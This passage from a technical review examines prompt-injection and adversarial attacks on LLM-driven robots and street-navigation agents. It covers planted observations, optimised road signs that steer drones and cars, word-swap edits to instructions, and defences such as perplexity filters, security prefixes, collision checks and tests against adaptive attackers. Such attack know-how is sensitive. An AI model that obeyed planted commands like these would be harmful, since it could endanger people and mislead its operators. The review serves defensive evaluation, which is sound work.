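Longer goals were harder to achieve through observations. When the attacker wanted four actions in a fixed order, the average attack success rate across three versions fell from 0.63 to 0.15. It stayed between 0.35 and 0.60 when the attack came through the task. Leading a navigation agent to a chosen address also takes a series of correct moves, so a planted observation may work much better for getting an agent lost than for leading it somewhere specific.

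Nagaraja and colleagues also tested two robots whose observations went into a single prompt, with one call to the model choosing both robots' actions. Adding the warning to the first robot's observations made the second carry out some of the attacker's actions in all five runs. Adding it to the second robot's observations never affected the first. With three robots, an injection into the first affected each of the others in three of five runs, and an injection into the third affected neither of the others.

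They attribute the pattern to the order of the prompt and argue that the model has already chosen the first robot's action before it reads the text in the second robot's observations. This explanation can't be right for a single call, because a language model reads the whole prompt before it writes any action. Their counts suggest that the model tends to give the extra work to a robot later in the list. When both robots' observations contained the warning, the second robot performed an average of 7.2 of the attacker's actions per run and the first performed 2.4.

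Giving each robot its own model call stopped the second robot from joining in. In the direct comparison, the second robot joined in three of five runs with a shared call and in none of five with separate calls, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.17). But it had also joined in all five shared-call runs of the first experiment, and pooling the two experiments makes chance an unlikely explanation. With separate calls, the first robot still obeyed the text in its own observations, and a carefully written variant of the attack reached the second robot in one of five runs through the robots' shared memory.

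In 13 of the 30 attacked runs with more than one robot, the team completed both its own task and the attacker's. A test that checks only whether the robots finished their own task would have recorded these runs as normal. Similarly, a navigation test that checks only whether the robot arrived would miss an attack that didn't prevent arrival.

### Commands on signs

Nagaraja and colleagues typed their notices directly into the observations. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used signs that a model had to read from an image. One language model proposed short commands and received feedback on which worked. An optimiser then chose the best combination of wording and colours. The attacker has no access to the target's weights but can query the target in advance and knows the developer's standing instructions to it, which someone putting up a poster in passing would not know.

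A sign succeeds if the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The table shows how often the model gave that answer with no sign and with the attacker's sign, on images the optimiser had not used.

| Task | GPT-4o, without / with sign | InternVL, without / with sign |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for an emergency landing | 0% / 71.4% | 21.9% / 52.2% |
| Finding a police car from a drone | 0% / 91.0% | 15.0% / 66.5% |
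| Choosing a car's next action | 2.1% / 81.9% | 33.1% / 51.3% |

In the driving task, InternVL gave the attacker's answer on 51% of the images with the sign, but it also did so on a third of them without the sign, so the sign added 18 percentage points.

Most of these tests involved single decisions on still images from a collection of just over a hundred, but in one test a simulated drone completed its landing. The drone went to the safe roof in every run without a sign and to the unsafe one in 92% of runs with a sign. Printed signs also worked on a small robot car. In one exchange, GPT-4o produced a warning that the car might hit something if it moved forward, and then a command to proceed because of the sign.

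Burbano and colleagues ran a control that Wen and colleagues' experiments lack, in which they optimised only the sign's colours and used wording that their search had not chosen. In the landing task, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 72.8% to 6.3% on the images used for the search, and in the police-car task it fell from 92% to zero. So having text on the sign was not enough to produce the attacker's answer. The control doesn't establish whether the same is true of meaningless suffixes, because a suffix only needs to cause some wrong move, and random text might do that.

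They also compared signs made for a single image with signs made for many. The single-image signs worked in 84% of cases on the images they were made for but only 48% on new ones, while the multi-image signs worked in 73% and 71%. A suffix fitted to one step of a route might likewise become less effective if it stays in the prompt for the next forty steps. Testers should therefore measure an edit's effect on prompts that weren't used to find it.

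Access to the weights gave Burbano and colleagues no significant advantage. But the gradient-based version of their attack could adjust only a sign's colours and position, so the result doesn't show whether using gradients to choose the words would have produced better ones.

A black-box attack can make an agent get lost by altering its camera images, without changing any words in its prompt. *AdvNav* (2026) disturbs the images that an agent sees throughout its route and reports success rates of 66% and 87% against MapGPT with two different models.

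### Replacing words by trial and error

Lyu and colleagues replaced the directions entirely when they gave an agent only the harmful request. All the other text attacks on navigation agents above add words, and none swaps individual words in the user's directions. *PINA* swaps words during its search, but only within the text it adds. These experiments therefore strengthen the evidence on readable insertions, particularly for indoor agents, but do not measure the effect of swapping words in the user's directions.

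The closest test of word swaps, *SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), uses robot arms. It trains a language model to attack by editing instructions. The attacker can change letters; replace, remove or add words; swap an object's attributes; or insert whole clauses. It learns from whether the robot fails, takes longer or breaks a constraint, without using the target's gradients. On six models that each completed more than 90% of their tasks without an attack, the edits reduced task success by 20.6%, made action sequences 55% longer and raised constraint violations by 33%.

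The high scores on unedited instructions avoid the floor effects that make many of VELMA's results hard to interpret. But the totals combine all kinds of edit, so they don't isolate the effect of swaps. Training rewards the attacking model for a failure only if the robot succeeded with the original instruction. It also penalizes the model based on how many characters it changes and how many editing steps it takes. Replacing one colour with another incurs only a small penalty, even if the instruction then describes a different object and the robot is right to pick it up.

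Navigation researchers have tried some less targeted changes to the user's words. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changes such as omitting or swapping words reduced task success by 25%. Its own benchmark for indoor agents masks words that contribute little to the route, capitalises important ones, and rewrites each instruction in four styles. It also places misleading phrases before the instruction, which the paper calls black-box, or in the system prompt, which it calls white-box although the attacker needs no weights or gradients. The same routes appear with harmless and misleading changes, so testers can use the harmless versions as controls.

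A feedback search for swaps in street directions could mostly use existing parts. The tester could use a language model to propose replacements, run VELMA on each edited instruction and keep the most damaging one, as *PINA* does with added text. Confirming that the chosen edit still describes the same route would take the most work.

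## Testing a defence

A defence can act on the incoming text, the prompt built from it, the way the model treats different parts of the prompt, or the move the model chooses. A meaningless suffix looks strange as text, but swapping "left" for "right" leaves an ordinary instruction, and the change becomes apparent only when the robot takes the wrong street. The entries in the table are inferred from how each defence works, because no known experiment compares all the defences on one street-view agent.

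| Defence | Meaningless insertion | Fluent insertion | One-word swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | Usually catches it | Rarely | Rarely |
| Digital signature on the directions | Catches it if made after signing | Catches it if made after signing | Catches it if made after signing |
| Comparing the text with the street | No | If it describes something absent | Sometimes, for landmarks |
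| Rewording the prompt | May reduce the harm | May reduce the harm slightly | Can't restore the lost word |
| Separating commands from data | Only if it arrives as data | Only if it arrives as data | Not inside the instruction |
| Collision check on the move | Only if the move would hit something | Only if the move would hit something | Only if the move would hit something |
| Comparing the move with a known destination | If the agent strays | If the agent strays | If the agent strays |

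### Checking the incoming text

A common filter measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict:

$$PPL = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ tokens. Suppose a 55-token instruction has an average negative log probability of 3 per token, which gives a perplexity of 20. Adding a suffix of ten meaningless tokens that average 10 raises the perplexity of the whole text only to 59, because the ordinary tokens keep the average low. The suffix alone has a perplexity of about 22,000. The filter should therefore score short stretches of text separately. Unusual shop names are also hard to predict, and they are common in Map2Seq, so a tester has to check how often the filter rejects genuine directions.

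Inserting a fluent remark about the street or swapping a turn word does not raise perplexity much. For example, "turn left at the first intersection" is about as predictable as "turn right at the first intersection".

A digital signature detects these edits without analysing the wording. The author's software computes a code from the directions and a secret key, and the robot rejects any text that doesn't match its code. This works well for stored routes, where the attacker edits the text after the author has finished. It doesn't protect against edits made before signing, unsigned notes or text in the observations. If untrusted software builds the prompt, the robot must also check that the signed text is unchanged in the prompt the model receives.

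Software can also compare the instruction with what the agent sees. *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Taioli, Rosa and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of instructions with mistakes that people might make through poor memory or confusion. The task is to detect whether an instruction contains an error and locate it. The paper's method also revealed errors in the validation sets of R2R-CE and RxR-CE, the two datasets researchers commonly use for this type of navigation.

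A detector that compares the instructions with what the agent sees might notice that an attacker changed "bakery" to "pharmacy" if the street has a bakery but no pharmacy. A swapped turn is harder to detect because a four-way intersection has a street on either side, so nothing contradicts the instructions until a later landmark fails to appear. By then the agent is already off the route. VELMA also misses some landmarks when the instructions are unaltered, so failing to find one is weak evidence of an attack.

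### Rewording the prompt

The first version of Wen and colleagues' paper proposes a defence called Navigational Prompt Engineering (NPE). It changes the prompt but not the model:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{w \in A} P_{LLM}\big(w \mid f(x_t \oplus \bar{x})\big)$$

The function $f$ reorganises the attacked prompt, with the stated aim of directing the model towards words that matter for navigation. However, the three forms that Wen and colleagues tested are general prompting techniques: telling the model to think step by step, telling it to divide the task into parts and work through them (plan-and-solve), and giving it a role to act in (role-play).

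They tested all three against suffixes made on LLaMA. The share of the lost task completion (TC) that a defence recovers is

$$R = \frac{TC_{\text{defended}} - TC_{\text{attacked}}}{TC_{\text{clean}} - TC_{\text{attacked}}}$$

Each cell in the table below gives the TC under attack with the defence, then the share recovered. The table omits the few-shot LLaMA agents, which complete almost no routes even without an attack.

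| Agent and dataset | Step by step | Plan-and-solve | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Touchdown | 4.5% / 47% | 4.5% / 47% | 5.0% / 63% |
| GPT-3.5, Map2Seq | 5.3% / 45% | 4.3% / 20% | 4.0% / 13% |
| VELMA-FT, Touchdown | 10.4% / 18% | 9.1% / 8% | 12.9% / 37% |
| VELMA-FT, Map2Seq | 6.3% / 7% | 9.3% / 16% | 21.4% / 51% |
| VELMA-RBL, Touchdown | 6.1% / 11% | 5.5% / 8% | 12.8% / 43% |
| VELMA-RBL, Map2Seq | 17.1% / 18% | 16.5% / 16% | 29.0% / 57% |

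Role-play worked best for both fine-tuned agents. On Touchdown, it raised VELMA-RBL's TC under attack from 3.9% to 12.8%, compared with 24.5% without an attack. If there were 800 routes, the agent completed about 102 instead of 31, a far larger increase than chance would produce. But for GPT-3.5 on Map2Seq, role-play was the weakest of the three and added only about four completed routes in 800.

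On Map2Seq, role-play recovered 87% of VELMA-RBL's losses in both shortest path distance and key point accuracy (KPA), but only 57% of its loss in TC. Small errors compound over a route, which could explain part of the gap. The agent may also have followed most of the route and then stopped in the wrong place. Wen and colleagues' KPA doesn't capture that error because it covers only intersections.

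The paper's percentage gains make the defence look more effective than the scores do because they are calculated relative to the attacked score. Role-play raises VELMA-FT's TC on Map2Seq by 463%, but only from 3.8% to 21.4%, well short of the clean 38.5%. Plain LLaMA's 700% rise on Map2Seq is from 0.1% to 0.8%, or from about one route in 800 to about six. The discussion of the results also reports VELMA-FT's Map2Seq gains as Touchdown gains, then repeats the same figures for Map2Seq. According to the paper's table, role-play raised VELMA-FT's TC on Touchdown by 61%, not 463%.

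It's unclear why the defence helped. In the printed formula, the model still picks one of five moves straight away. If the agent ran that way, the model never wrote out steps or a plan, and the request to do so only added text to the prompt. That text might have moved the suffix further from the point where the model predicts the move, or disturbed a suffix that worked only in the exact prompt the search used. Role-play helped the fine-tuned agents most, which is a little surprising because they had learned a fixed template with no roles. Neutral text of the same length in the same place would be a good control.

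Wen and colleagues also give no scores for the defence on clean prompts. These techniques became popular because they improve language models' answers to ordinary questions, so they might also improve navigation when there is no attack. The published scores therefore don't show whether the defence protects against the suffix or improves navigation in general.

*PINA* tests a self-reminder, a sentence before each instruction that tells the agent to keep to its original goal. With NavGPT on GPT-3.5, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 75% to 68.8%. If there were 16 cases, as the reported rates suggest, that is one fewer successful attack. The reminder recovered 18% of the loss in SPL, which rewards short successful paths, but 77% of the loss in nDTW, which measures similarity to the reference path. *PINA* calls this an adaptive defence but doesn't report optimising the attack again with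 the reminder in place, or any results for the reminder without an attack.

A reminder of the original goal can't help much against a swap. If the attacker has replaced the turn word, the goal the model reads is already the attacker's version.

The owner could instead retrain the model. *Adversarial Reinforced Instruction Attacker for Robust Vision-Language Navigation* (2021) trained an indoor agent on instructions with altered words. In the examples shown, the agent learned to use the words around an altered one, while an agent without this training became confused. Relying on the surrounding words makes sense when a landmark name is damaged. But if the training swaps turn words and still rewards the original route, the agent learns to disregard turn words.

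### Separating trusted commands from untrusted text

Another approach is to mark which parts of the prompt the model should obey. In spotlighting, the developer marks or transforms outside text so that the model can recognise it as data. In VELMA, this could protect the observation lines or a notes field, but not the instruction, which is a trusted command.

*SafeEmbodAI* (Zhang, Braunl and colleagues, 2024) tested a three-part defence on a simulated robot that ran on GPT-4o and had to find a red can using a camera and LiDAR. The attacker added text to some of the human instructions during a run, such as an order to turn away on seeing the can. The first part of the defence, a less usual one, was a security prefix in the system prompt, which warned the model that human instructions might come from an attacker and asked it to prioritise its task. The second was a record of previous commands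 and their results, which gave the model some memory, and the third was a collision check on each forward or backward movement.

The prefix had a good chance of working because the system prompt already contained the task of finding the can, so the model could compare a suspicious instruction with text the attacker couldn't edit. VELMA has no second copy of its route, so even with the same warning, it would have no trusted instructions to use in place of suspicious ones.

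Zhang and colleagues measured performance with a mission-oriented exploration rate (MOER). For $N$ trials,

$$MOER = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \frac{s_j}{S_{\max}}\, t_j$$

where $s_j$ is the number of steps in trial $j$ and $S_{\max}$ is the average number of steps in a trial that uses all the available time. The factor $t_j$ is $S_{\max}/s_j$ for a completed trial, which makes its score exactly 1. It is 0.6 if time ran out and 0.3 if an accident ended the trial. A robot that wandered around safely until the time limit in every trial would score about 0.6, so MOER is not a success rate.

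The experiment included clean and attacked runs, each with and without the defence. Neither Wen and colleagues nor *PINA* provides all four combinations. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Environment | Clean, without / with defence | Attacked, without / with defence | Loss to the attack, without / with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 0.76 / 1.00 | 0.56 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.21 |
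| Static obstacles | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.16 / 0.61 | 0.55 / 0.15 |
| Moving obstacles | 0.35 / 0.78 | 0.25 / 0.32 | 0.10 / 0.46 |
| Both kinds | 0.30 / 0.64 | 0.12 / 0.44 | 0.18 / 0.20 |

The 267% improvement reported in the abstract is a rise from 0.12 to 0.44 under attack, in the environment with both kinds of obstacle. But the defence raised the clean score there by slightly more, from 0.30 to 0.64, so the attack lowered the score by about the same amount with or without the defence. The defence clearly reduced this drop only with static obstacles.

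The defence looks better when losses are measured relative to the clean score. With both kinds of obstacle, the robot kept 40% of its clean score under attack without the defence and 69% with it. The defended robot kept the larger share in three of the four environments, but did worse with moving obstacles. Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of trials, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The defence probably protects the robot somewhat, but much of the improvement seems to come from making the robot better at the task overall.

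The defence improved performance but also required more computation. In clean runs without obstacles, completed trials used an average of 7,977 tokens without the defence and 10,918 with it, an increase of 37%.

*Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a longer study by the same research group, reports one experiment in the same four environments and another that compares two attacks. Many figures in the first experiment, including step counts, token counts and distances, exactly match those in *SafeEmbodAI*, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Its headline improvement of 325% is an average of percentage changes in very different measures. One of these is the share of steps at which the model reported an attack, which rose from 0.02 to 0.35 with static obstacles, an increase of 1,650%.

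The second experiment, which is new, covers two kinds of attack. The obvious attack uses openly harmful orders, such as driving into an obstacle, while goal hijacking uses a plausible order that conflicts with the task. Between 30% and 100% of the instructions in a run were malicious, and the results are averages weighted towards the higher attack rates. Without an attack or a defence, MOER was 0.50 and each response took 4.7 seconds.

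| Measure | Obvious attack, without / with defence | Goal hijacking, without / with defence |
|---|---|---|
| MOER | 0.22 / 0.50 | 0.13 / 0.23 |
| Share of attacks flagged (recall) | 25% / 30% | 0% / 32% |
| Share of flags that were correct (precision) | 86% / 94% | 0% / 91% |
| Response time | 5.6 s / 6.6 s | 5.6 s / 7.1 s |

Under the obvious attack, the defended robot did as well as the undefended robot did without an attack, but the model flagged only 30% of the malicious instructions, so detection can't explain most of the recovery. The model may have ignored some orders without flagging them, and the collision check could block an order to crash whether or not the model flagged it. The experiment didn't test the defended robot without an attack, so part of the gain may again come from a general improvement in performance. The defence recovered only about a quarter of the loss under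 goal hijacking, which is closer to an attack on directions.

The high precision comes partly from runs in which every instruction is malicious, so every flag is correct. These runs count for 40% of the weighted average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their defence may raise false alarms and overreact to harmless variations in wording, but they didn't measure how often this happens in clean runs.

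In tests on a physical robot in a laboratory with a single fixed layout, the defence raised MOER from 0.36 to 0.50 under the obvious attack and from 0.25 to 0.32 under goal hijacking. It added 0.06 seconds to each response, compared with 1.0 to 1.6 seconds in simulation.

### Checking the chosen move

A check on the model's output doesn't need to recognise the attack, only a bad move. The collision check in both studies approves a movement of length $d$ if

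$$l(\theta) - |d| \ge d_{\min} \quad \text{for every } \theta \in [-r, r]$$

where $l(\theta)$ is the LiDAR distance to the nearest obstacle at angle $\theta$ from the robot's heading, $r$ is the width of the checked area on each side, and $d_{\min}$ is the required safety distance. If a move fails, the software asks the model again, up to three times, and then ends the mission. An attacker who makes the model keep proposing unsafe moves can thus still stop the robot, though without a crash.

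The rule approves all turns, so if an attacker replaces "right" with "left" and both streets are clear, the robot drives safely to the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues also describe two broader checks by other researchers. RoboGuard converts general safety goals into rules for the robot's current surroundings and changes plans that break them. Hafez and colleagues constrain the robot's behaviour so that it stays safe whatever the model outputs. Both checks are useful against dangerous movements, but they may not stop the robot from taking a wrong street that is safe.

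Software can use a map to reject a move into a street that doesn't exist, but to reject a move into the wrong street it also needs trustworthy information about the route, such as a destination that the user entered separately. It can then measure the distance to the goal after every move. In the lost run on the invented grid, this distance rises from 5 edges to 6 halfway along the first wrong block, so a simple check would detect the error almost immediately. In the parallel run the distance never rises, so the check would miss the deviation. Correct routes sometimes lead away from the goal for a while, so a strict threshold would cause false alarms. A robot with a complete map and a reliable destination could also plan the whole route itself, and would need the directions only if the user wanted a particular path.

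Experiments on text applications support checking outputs outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups meant to keep secrets from leaking. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user received it, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Checking for leaks is easier than checking navigation, though, because a developer knows the secret in advance and can search for it, while the word "left" is correct at some corners and wrong at others.

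### An attacker who knows the defence

Testing a defence only with old attacks shows whether it stops attackers who don't know about it. An adaptive attacker changes the attack to get past the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the common practice of reusing fixed collections of attack prompts, and argues that a robust defence often looks easier to build than it is when the simulated attacker is static or has little computing power.

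Adaptive attacks have broken many published defences. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two earlier studies, in which such attacks succeeded more than half the time against eight defences and more than 90% of the time against twelve others. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on the same tasks, using spotlighting and other defences, and found that a defence chosen for its results on fixed attacks can fail once the attacker optimises against it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar experience with Google's own model and warns that a model trained on known attacks may not resist new ones.

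None of these studies tested street navigation, and many of their attacks inject a second task, which a suffix attack doesn't need to do. But the defences failed for a reason that also applies to navigation. An attacker who can find a harmful string for one prompt by searching can usually repeat the search on the prompt that the defence produces.

For Wen and colleagues' suffixes, the adaptive search would be

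$$\max_{\bar{x}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_t \oplus \bar{x}),\, a^*_t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x_t \oplus \bar{x}) = 0$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for the correct move $a^*_t$, $f$ is the rewording and $D$ is a filter that returns 1 when it raises an alarm. If the agent uses role-play, the role-play text has to be in the prompt during the search. If it has a perplexity filter, the attacker discards tokens that would trigger it. The experiments describe no such search, so the 43% and 57% that VELMA-RBL recovered are best read as results against an attacker who was unaware of the defence. To adapt *PINA*'s attack, the tester would add the reminder to the simulated agent and restart the rewriting. For a collision check, the attacker would look only for wrong moves into clear streets.

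The tester also has to decide what the attacker knows. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) offers a sensible definition for web agents: the attacker knows how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, and receives feedback from it, but has no access to its weights or gradients. A defence that fails under these conditions depends on secrecy, and its owner should assume that attackers will eventually learn how it works.

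An attacker needs only one method that works, so *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) calls for tests with a broad set of existing attacks and a best effort to adapt them. The set should include simple attacks, because Cui and colleagues found simple attack instructions more effective than complex ones. They also found that defences in the prompt and in the model both had limitations in real applications.

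### A minimal test

The smallest useful test runs the same routes under four conditions.

| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean instruction | $A$ | $B$ |
| Edited instruction | $C$ | $D$ |

If the letters stand for task completion, the improvement under attack divides into two parts:

$$D - C = (B - A) + \big[(A - C) - (B - D)\big]$$

The first part is the general gain, which the owner gets even without an attacker. The part in square brackets is the protection, or how much less the attack harms the agent when the defence is on.

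For VELMA-RBL with role-play on Touchdown, $A$ is 24.5%, $C$ is 3.9% and $D$ is 12.8%, but Wen and colleagues don't report $B$. If $B$ were also 24.5%, the whole improvement of 8.9 points would be protection. If $B$ were 33.4%, the improvement would be entirely general, and the attack would still lower the agent's score by 20.6 points. If $B$ were 20%, the protection would be 13.4 points, but with the defence on, the agent would fail about 36 more clean routes in every 800, so someone who expects few attacks might reasonably turn it off.

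When scores are close to zero, the tester should also report $C/A$ and $D/B$, the shares of the clean score that remain under attack. Because the protection is a difference between two differences, estimating it as precisely as a single difference takes about twice as many routes per condition if the four sets of runs are independent.

Testers should run the defended agent on instructions edited by both the original attack and a version adapted to the defence. They should give the adapted search at least as many attempts as the original and judge the defence by the worst result. Testing a random edit of the same length, with and without the defence, helps to show whether the defence stops the attack in particular or just makes the agent less sensitive to stray text.

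A defence that raises alarms also needs a rule for what happens next. The robot might stop, ask the user or carry on with a warning. If it stops, the attacker has still kept it from finishing its route, so the tester should report safe stops separately from completed routes. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* counts an attack as successful only if the target action comes before the first alarm. In navigation, the target action would be the first wrong move. An alarm 20 steps later is too late to prevent that error, though it may help someone recover the robot.

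The tester should measure false alarms on clean runs and on harmless rewordings that people have confirmed describe the same route. If a check runs at every step and raises a false alarm with probability $q$ each time, independently, the share of clean runs with at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - q)^T$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. A rate of 1% per step sounds low, but on a 40-step route it interrupts 33% of clean runs. A filter that reads the instruction once at the start has only one chance to raise a false alarm, though it also can't catch anything added later.

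Delay accumulates in the same way. Zhang and colleagues' defence added 1.0 to 1.6 seconds to each simulated response, which would add 40 to 63 seconds to a 40-step route. The tester should report the typical and longest delay per step, and measure both in runs without an attack, since the attack can slow the model down. A pause of a second or two is probably harmless while a delivery robot waits on the pavement, but may be dangerous for a vehicle that has entered an intersection.
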